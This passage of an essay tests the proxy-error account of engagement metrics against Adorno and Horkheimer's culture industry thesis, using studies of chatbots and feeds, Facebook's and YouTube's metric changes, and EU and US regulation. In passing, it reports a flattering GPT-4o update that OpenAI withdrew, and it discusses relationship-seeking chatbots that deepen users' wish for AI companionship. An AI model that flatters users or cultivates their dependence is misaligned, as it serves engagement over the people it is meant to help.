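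*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper Carroll also worked on, proposes that companies estimate such shifts before releasing a recommender. A model learns how users' choices change over time, a designer specifies which changes are safe, and training penalizes the recommender for causing others. In simulation, recommenders trained this way stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. Because real users' preferences are unknown, unlike those of the simulated users, a company could check only whether the model predicted their behaviour. Someone would also still have to decide which shifts are safe.

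### Whether chatbots do

Experiments on chatbots have come closer to measuring wants directly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger.

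Most of the gap came from the group that chatted with a human, so it does not prove that chatbots create a demand for themselves. The group sizes behind the study's statistical tests imply that about 68 per cent of the AI group and 62 per cent of the human group had chosen an AI before the chat. The AI group's preference therefore barely changed overall, while five minutes with a stranger made people in the human group considerably more willing to talk to another stranger.

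People who had asked for a human but got a chatbot came away with a higher opinion of AI emotional support, matching the one that people who had wanted a chatbot held beforehand. They may just have learned what it was like. Someone who avoids olives may try one and like it, and her choices will then change without the olive grower having manufactured a need.

Shi and colleagues also used the month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. This is better evidence than a choice made straight after one chat, because any effect of novelty had a month to fade.

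*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study so far, separates wanting something from liking it. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and assigned the versions at random.

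In the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People found the warm versions slightly less engaging than at first and liked the cold ones more. Yet participants who used the warm versions finished 5.83 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship. They were also sadder when conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month among users of all versions, but mostly in the last week, when everyone knew access was about to stop.

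Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Their figures imply that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more would fall into this group. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the figure was one more for every 11 people.

The warm versions had no discernible effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once, the warm versions had no significant effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later. This desire therefore seems to develop only with repeated exposure.

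These results only partly support the idea of manufactured need. Use changed what people wanted, but people in the ten-week example came to enjoy formula more, while people in the trial came to enjoy the warm chatbot less. A company that counted return visits as a sign of enjoyment would be making an ordinary proxy error. The growing appreciation of the cold versions fits the ten-week pattern better, but few critics would call that a false need.

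Other experiments show that chatbots designed to persuade can change people's minds. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots that argued for more or for less defence spending moved people's stated preferences in opposite directions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that even short exchanges can have lasting effects on moral values. Deliberate persuasion is a different process from one in which a system cultivates a taste because that taste raises the system's score. Nobody has yet shown the second process in a commercial product.

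### What makes a need false

Even a critic with perfect evidence of a preference shift would need a reason to object to it. Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Institute for Social Research, gave the best-known reason in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He defined false needs as those that particular social interests impose on individuals to repress them, and that perpetuate toil, aggression, misery and injustice. He thought most needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest were false, however much people enjoyed satisfying them.

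His definition considers both a need's origin and its effects. In the ten-week example, the user's new taste meets the first condition because the company gains from it. It may not meet the second, because a liking for formula stories need not make anybody miserable. Marcuse added that individuals must finally decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only once they are free to give their own answer. In practice, this lets a critic set aside a contented user's judgement by replying that she isn't free yet.

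In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster examined how preferences form, using the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. They form when people lose interest in what they cannot have, without noticing or controlling the change. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less and from learning by experience. In his view, satisfying an adaptive preference does not show that an arrangement is just, because the lack of alternatives produced the preference.

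On Elster's account, a lack of alternatives cannot explain a user's taste for formulaic stories if she knows both kinds, can get either whenever she likes and still chooses the formulaic ones. If the app has stopped showing her demanding stories and she has stopped missing them, her position is similar to that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster also expected adaptive preferences to reverse when circumstances change, whereas the effects of learning usually last. A company could test this by restoring a mixed selection for two months and seeing whether her tastes return to what they were. The test would miss tastes that persist because they are addictive.

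The swimming teacher may then differ from the app in that the child knows she is learning to swim. Her parents chose the lessons for that purpose, and she can compare swimming with watching television at any time. The app changed its user's tastes without her knowledge and narrowed her basis for comparison in the process. A critic can object to this without claiming that formula stories are worthless, because the same objection would apply to an app that secretly trained people to love Beethoven.

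This answer also weakens the charge of paternalism, the complaint that critics of mass culture claim to know better than adults what is good for them. Judging that a want arose badly is different from overriding it. A company could tell new users that most people who read formulaic stories for two weeks come to prefer them, and let them choose. That would appeal to users' reflective preferences, the ones they would endorse after informed consideration. Some users would choose the formulaic stories, and a critic who still objected would have to defend an opinion about stories, which is harder.

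Adorno and Horkheimer seldom limited their criticism to how wants are formed. In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, objected that their wider argument turned criticism against reason itself. If domination has corrupted every standard of reason, it has also corrupted the standards they use to identify domination, so their argument relies on what it denies. The same objection applies to needs. If the system has shaped everyone's wants, including the critic's preference for difficult music, nobody is in a position to call another person's need false.

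The usual reply is immanent critique, which judges a practice by its own stated standards. The 1944 chapter often does this. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that the industry "perpetually cheats its consumers of what it perpetually promises", and compared the audience to a diner who has to be satisfied with the menu. The industry promised an escape from drudgery, but its films led back to it. A critic can make this complaint without knowing anyone's true needs, because the industry itself made the promise.

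A company that advertises companionship can be judged by whether its customers are less lonely. The chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would have failed that test, at least over four weeks. Adorno also judged the culture industry by its own promise when he wrote in the 1960s that its substitute gratification cheats people of the happiness it projects.

Immanent critique answers Habermas, but it gives no grounds for criticizing a seller who promises little and delivers it. If the app's seller promised ten weeks of stories that the user would enjoy, the seller kept that promise. When a seller does break a promise, the fault is a gap between a stated goal and the result, which an engineer would recognize as a failure to meet the target. This version of the thesis therefore has the most secure standard but adds the least to Goodhart's law.

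### Seeing through the product and using it anyway

The chapter's last line describes consumers who see through the culture industry's products and use them anyway. In *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, Adorno described these consumers as close to deceiving themselves. He wrote that people want even a transparent deception if it brings a moment's gratification, because they sense that life would be intolerable without it.

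Adorno was more hopeful in "Free Time", a 1969 radio lecture. The Institute had studied how Germans responded to the 1966 wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands and the German diplomat Claus von Amsberg, which the press and television had covered at enormous length. Adorno had expected people to treat the wedding as momentous. Many did enjoy the spectacle, but when interviewers asked about its political importance, they soberly judged that it mattered little. Adorno let this evidence correct his theory. He concluded that people accept what the culture industry offers with some reservation, and that their real interests are still strong enough to resist complete absorption.

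Later researchers developed this reservation further. In a 1973 paper on television, the sociologist Stuart Hall argued that viewers can take a programme as its makers intended, accept it in part, or read it against the intended meaning. John Fiske went further in *Understanding Popular Culture* (1989), which treats commercial products as raw material from which audiences make their own culture. In one of his examples, young Aboriginal Australians watching old westerns cheered when the Indians attacked the wagon train.

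Even the 1944 chapter describes people who use the industry for their own ends. Adorno and Horkheimer mention a housewife who sits in the dark cinema because nobody can watch her there, and unemployed people who go in to keep warm in winter and cool in summer. Each of their tickets would have counted as demand for the film.

Research on active audiences is a good reason not to infer a product's effects on people from the product alone. But it is a weaker defence of the industry than it can seem, because people can interpret a product freely and still have little say over what the system offers next. Viewers who cheer for the villains in a western have still watched it, and the studio will make another. On a modern feed, a hostile response may even bring more of the same content, as X's treatment of angry replies shows.

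Economists have since measured one reason why people might keep using something they have doubts about. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users. They offered some participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made people want them somewhat less, so the apps are habit-forming.

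Another group could set daily limits on their own phones but were not paid to do so. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. People who were fully content with how much they used the apps would have had no reason to set limits. Allcott and colleagues estimate from an economic model that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. They also found that people partly fail to anticipate these problems, contrary to the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

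The habit is a real but modest preference shift, and the rest of the result fits proxy failure well. By this estimate, a company that treats viewing time as a sign of benefit is wrong about almost a third of that time. The estimate depends on the model, and it leaves more than two thirds of use unexplained by self-control problems.

A person with perfect self-control may still be stuck on a platform because everyone else uses it. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so by the usual economic test the students valued both products. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of most students at the university, including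 the participant's own. On average, students would pay $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. The offers were real, and the researchers carried some of them out.

The two answers are consistent because a student who leaves alone misses jokes, gossip and invitations, but misses much less if everyone else leaves too. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed.

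This gives some support to the chapter's claim that people would feel no great urge to use cinemas and radio if the existence of these institutions no longer obliged them to. The evidence covers only two apps and one age group, and many students preferred to keep the apps. But those who wanted everyone to leave were each responding sensibly to what the others did. They had not mistaken their own interests, and their tastes need not have changed. Matching the feed more closely to each student's tastes would not make it easier for any of them to leave, and it could make leaving harder by giving the others more reason to stay.

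## Who sets the objective

A feed can fit its users' tastes exactly and still serve an aim that none of them chose, because someone at the company decides what the ranking should maximize. The Goodhart diagnosis treats a harmful metric as an error that the company should want to correct. The culture industry thesis holds that the metric serves the company's owners and would still serve them after any correction. The two accounts therefore lead to different expectations about what happens when a company learns that its metric does harm.

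### What each account predicts

Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that standardization was the result not of "a law of movement in technology as such but of its ...". Kurz (2014), in *The culture industry in the 21st century*, takes that function to be profit, with social control as a side effect. In his view, economic relations shape the technology, so better technology under the same owners would serve much the same purpose.

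Suppose an experiment shows that demoting angry posts makes users more satisfied but cuts viewing time by 1 per cent. If the company used viewing time as a rough measure of satisfaction, it now has better evidence and should demote the posts. If it valued viewing time because it sells attention, it has only learned what the change would cost, and should refuse or make the change only where little money is at stake. If viewing time had gone up, we would expect the same decision under both explanations. Only changes that help users at some cost to the company can distinguish between the two.

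The function account is testable only if it limits what counts as an investment in future profit, because a defender could otherwise describe almost any concession that way. A company that permanently gave up revenue for its users' sake, with no expected return and no outside pressure, would be evidence against the account. A company's slowness to respond to harm doesn't by itself support the account, since evidence of harm is often unclear.

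### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that started conversations among friends and family. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) presented this as a return to the company's original purpose. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that he was "changing the goal I give our product teams", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than talking to others, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

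Internal documents later revealed another motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives are compatible. In a training video, one employee spoke of an ethical duty to users and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

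The new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), gave points to each kind of interaction. CNN's Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* how staff set the points in little more than a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would then write. The points therefore reflected both what users valued and what kept them posting.

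Facebook's formula gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment could qualify with as few as five words or word fragments, and comments in a quarrel earned as much as those in a friendly conversation. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained about the change to Facebook's algorithm in the autumn of 2018. A BuzzFeed post that mocked white people had attracted 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. In Poland, one political party's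 social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own conduct, but the researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

Facebook's responses varied with the problem:

| What Facebook learned or considered | What it did |
|---|---|
| April 2018: the metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India | By late September, it had a "more balanced strategy" with more video in 11 countries |
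| 2018–19: the metric rewarded angry and misleading posts that people reshared | In spring 2020, it removed the boost for expected chains of reshares from posts on civic and health topics |
| April 2020: staff proposed removing that boost more widely | Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI |
| 2020: the "angry" reaction still earned points | It cut the weight from 5 to 1.5, and then announced a cut to zero |
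| 2021: surveys showed that users wanted less politics | It expanded tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts |

When the metric reduced daily use, Facebook adjusted it within about five months. After its researchers' warnings, the company took roughly a year and a half to make a partial change to reshares, and then declined to extend it, as the function account predicts. The condition in Zuckerberg's refusal also meant that Facebook was using MSI to judge a proposal to repair MSI. That could happen in a company that sincerely mistook its metric for its goal, but by then staff had told Zuckerberg about the side effects.

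The evidence is limited because a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, supplied the documents, and the account of the refusal comes from an employee's memo about a meeting. Adding video in India may also have been easier than working out which reshares did harm. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 note in which time spent viewing the News Feed rose, along with revenue and daily users. The two figures may measure different things. If total time did fall, Facebook gave up some viewing but got more of the daily use it was worried about losing.

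### YouTube's three metrics

YouTube has changed its metric more readily, which seems to favour the error account. Cristos Goodrow, who ran its recommendation engineering, described the changes in a company blog post in 2021. YouTube first ranked videos by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it switched to watch time, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Later it began surveying people, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars, which it called valued watch time. Most people don't answer the surveys, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

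When YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, it replaced a proxy that was failing the company as well as its viewers. Someone who closes a misleading video after five seconds sees few advertisements. In 2012 YouTube also set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016. It therefore no longer needed high view counts, which fell after the change.

A smaller decision is harder to explain by immediate profit. In John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), Goodrow recalls an experiment in which YouTube stopped recommending lurid, tabloid-style videos. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by half a per cent, but managers kept the change because they thought it was better for viewers. Within three months, watch time had recovered and grown. The managers seem to have accepted the loss without knowing it would be temporary, though the loss was small.

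Other proposals met more resistance. Mark Bergen reported in Bloomberg in 2019 that Google engineer Yonatan Zunger had suggested in 2016 that YouTube stop recommending troubling videos that fell just short of breaking its rules. YouTube turned him down, then adopted a similar policy in January 2019. By then it had faced a great deal of bad press and a boycott by advertisers, who, unlike viewers, can withdraw money directly.

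YouTube's valued watch time uses a survey to filter out time that people regret, but it still counts minutes. A five-star video that solves a problem in one minute adds one minute, while a four-star video that lasts an hour adds sixty. To choose between the two accounts, an outsider would need to know how many minutes YouTube would give up for a higher rating.

### Whether ordinary economics is enough

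In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of employees who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Suppose a product team will work ten days a month for its salary and doesn't mind how it divides them between raising engagement and protecting users' trust. The company needs both, and its profit is the number of days spent on one multiplied by the number spent on the other. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. A bonus for engagement might persuade the team to work fourteen days, but the team would spend all of them on engagement, and profit would be 14 × 0 = 0. The company earns more by paying no bonus, even if it can measure engagement perfectly.

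This is a version of the error account, since the company that chose the incentive suffers the loss. It can explain why a company damages its own reputation by rewarding engineers for clicks, but not why it would keep the incentive after finding out about the damage.

Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers. If revenue were proportional to attention, a change that cut attention by 1 per cent would reduce revenue by about $860 million a year. Users' well-being affects that calculation only if it changes how long they stay or what advertisers will pay. People may leave an app that makes them miserable, but they have little reason to leave if their angry comments make politics worse for everyone else. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality, a concept that doesn't depend on a theory of culture.

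Competition makes restraint even harder. Suppose two apps each earn 8 when neither limits teenagers' use, and 9 when both do, because parents trust them more. If only one sets limits, it earns 6 and its rival earns 12. Each app earns more without limits whatever the other does, so neither sets them, even if their managers mean well. Both would earn more under a rule that required limits of both.

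Economics therefore explains most of the pattern without Adorno. It explains less well why Facebook's managers described the problem as they did. Metz reports that in July 2020, staff deciding whether the "angry" reaction should be worth 0 or 0.5 points asked the communications department which would be more "externally defendable", then chose 0. Facebook was setting part of the formula by how well it could justify the number, which is close to Adorno's claim that an industry's supposed standard can serve as its excuse. But the choice probably also improved the feed, so picking a number that is easy to defend isn't necessarily dishonest.

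Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company, so shareholders cannot force him to maximize profit. Adorno and Horkheimer traced the industry's direction to "the hidden subjective purposes of company directors". On the reading that stresses executives' own rules, one person's idea of a healthy business could matter as much as the market. That makes the outcome less inevitable than either Kurz or a simple model of profit implies.

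### Miège and the plural "industries"

The French media theorist Bernard Miège objected to the singular in "culture industry". In *The Capitalization of Cultural Production* (1989), he argued that the cultural industries work in different ways and that economics does not determine what they produce. A book publisher sells separate copies and spreads its risk over a catalogue, because it can't tell which title will succeed. A commercial broadcaster fills a continuous schedule and sells the audience to advertisers. Industrial methods made culture more commercial, but they also made new kinds of work possible.

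If Miège is right, the choice of metric should depend on how a company makes money, and a subscription service should have less reason than Facebook to prolong a session. The difference may be smaller in practice. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* explains that commercial services favour the usual measures of personalization because these measures align with retention and subscriptions. They also describe one customer at a time, so a subscription service has little more reason than an advertising business to care about a population's shared culture.

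Chatbots are a test because some of their makers have begun to change business models. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would try advertisements in ChatGPT, and in February it began showing them to American adults on the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised to keep advertisements separate from answers and said it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Microsoft had shown advertisements in its chatbot since 2023. Anthropic announced in February that Claude would not have advertisements, arguing that they would create an incentive to prolong conversations.

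Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI as the advertising trial began, wrote in the New York Times that the first advertisements would probably follow the company's principles, but she worried that advertising revenue would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules later. The error account gives no particular reason to expect this. A comparison of OpenAI before and after advertising would still need care, because before it sold any advertising, the company had favoured a version of GPT-4o that brought people back more often.

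### Answering back

According to the 1944 chapter, "no machinery of rejoinder has been devised" for radio. Amateur broadcasters had to accept organization from above, and the official stations used talent scouts and studio competitions to absorb any spontaneity from the public. Platform users can publish without an audition and reply to anyone, so a feed differs from radio in more than its number of channels. Chatbot users can also reject an answer and ask for a harsher one.

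However, a reply to a post addresses the post and not how Facebook ranks it. People who criticized BuzzFeed's post helped it spread because Facebook counted their criticism as meaningful interaction. Similarly, a prompt changes the next answer but not what the developer rewards in training. Peretti's email did concern the ranking, and it reached a senior official because he ran a large publisher. Facebook's data scientists cited it in a memo, but Facebook did not make the broader change they wanted.

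Facebook once had something closer to a "machinery of rejoinder". From 2009 its users could vote on changes to its policies. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing the votes, and 88 per cent were against. The result was binding only if 30 per cent of Facebook's roughly one billion users took part, so the company made the changes. Informal protest has sometimes worked better, as when complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But users could see that fault for themselves, and they are less likely to notice an objective that gives slightly more weight to arguments.

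### Other objectives

Both accounts allow for remedies, but they differ on which ones companies will accept and what will happen next.

| Remedy | If the metric was an error | If the metric serves its owners |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by stated preference | Companies switch once surveys prove more accurate | Companies use surveys mainly to predict who will stay |
| Bridging-based ranking | It spreads once tests show that it reduces hostility | It stays in features that earn little |
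| Commonality metrics | They fill a gap in what companies measure | They need an owner with a different purpose |
| User-chosen feeds | People correct the company's guesses | The option exists, but the default stays the same |
| Legal action | It supplies evidence and a deadline | It changes what is profitable, and companies look for the cheapest way to comply |

Ranking by stated preference can please users at other people's expense, since they may ask for attacks on their opponents. Bridging-based ranking tries to avoid this by favouring items that people who usually disagree both approve of. X uses it to decide which Community Notes, the corrections that users write, to attach to posts. In simplified form, its model is:

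predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates these quantities from past ratings and selects notes by general helpfulness. For example, with the baseline and generosity set at 0, suppose Note A has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.8, while Note B has a helpfulness of 0.4 and a viewpoint of 0.1. Raters with a viewpoint of +1 would give A 0.9 and B 0.5, while raters at −1 would give A −0.7 and B 0.3. If three quarters of the raters are at +1, A has the higher average, 0.50 to 0.45. Bridging selects B because its support depends less on who is rating. The method also relies on a judgement about what is good, and it can reject a true statement that one side refuses to accept.

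*Commonality in Recommender Systems* proposes a metric for how far recommendations make a whole population of users familiar with chosen categories of work, such as films from neglected regions. Human editors, answerable to a wider community, choose the categories. The metric multiplies the users' individual chances of becoming familiar with a category. Two users with chances of 90 and 10 per cent give a result of 0.09, while two with 50 per cent each give 0.25, although the average chance is the same. The idea comes from public-service broadcasting, which is supposed to reach everyone with varied material.

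This remedy changes who sets the objective as well as how they measure success. On the function account, a public broadcaster would be more willing than Netflix to use such a metric because it doesn't need to maximize advertising revenue, though it may still chase viewing figures to defend its funding. Users might reasonably ask why an editor's idea of good culture should replace an executive's, which is why *Commonality in Recommender Systems* calls for the editors to be accountable.

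Letting users choose their feeds avoids that question but depends heavily on the default. EU law already requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose it, an EU official said in the Armenian outlet mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). Most people may prefer the personalized feed, or not know about the alternative, or find it dull because it was never meant to be good. The chronological feed was far more popular among Gauthier and colleagues' participants on X. The two groups aren't comparable, but the gap is a reason not to generalize from the TikTok figure.

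### Addictive design and the law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender in a preliminary finding (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).

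On 6 November the Commission turned to TikTok's ranking. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports the preliminary finding that the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about topics such as depression and body image, and that TikTok's safeguards don't work. TikTok called the Commission's statements inaccurate and can contest the findings. An official told mitk.am that TikTok should give explicit signals, such as pressing the "not interested" button, more weight than engagement. An engineer might propose the same kind of repair to the proxy, but the Commission can back it with a fine of up to 6 per cent of TikTok's worldwide annual turnover if the company loses.

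The Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes. It would be the first EU consumer law to deal directly with features designed to maximize engagement, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. It would let users switch off features such as endless scrolling. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt, who objects that an off switch leaves the responsibility with the user. Her group wants these features off by default. TikTok's 0.2 per cent suggests that the default setting could matter a great deal.

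American cases have moved faster and already cost companies money. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Both companies appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in early November, when Snap settled (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). About 9,800 personal injury cases against the four largest companies remain (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*). Plaintiffs have started to make similar claims about chatbots. State attorneys general are among those suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's design for children (UA.News, *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers' mental health*).

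The largest agreement is Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general in August, in which it admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts its value at up to $17.1 billion. By default, users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed. The settlement does not address infinite scroll, and the campaigner Meetali Jain complained that it relies on parents without dealing with the default algorithms.

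Around $5 billion of the settlement depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable terms. If they do, Meta's default limit for teenagers will fall from two hours to one, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta's chief legal officer said that the framework would succeed only if other platforms followed. Meta's position is consistent with the example of the two apps, where restraint benefits a company only if its rival is bound by it too, but also with simply wanting competitors to bear the same costs.

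Neither explanation requires Meta to have discovered an error. The settlement limits how long teenagers can use the product but leaves Meta free to maximize engagement within that time. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff and can report problems to the states. But its recommendations are mostly non-binding, and Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential. Parents may therefore never learn what the auditor finds.
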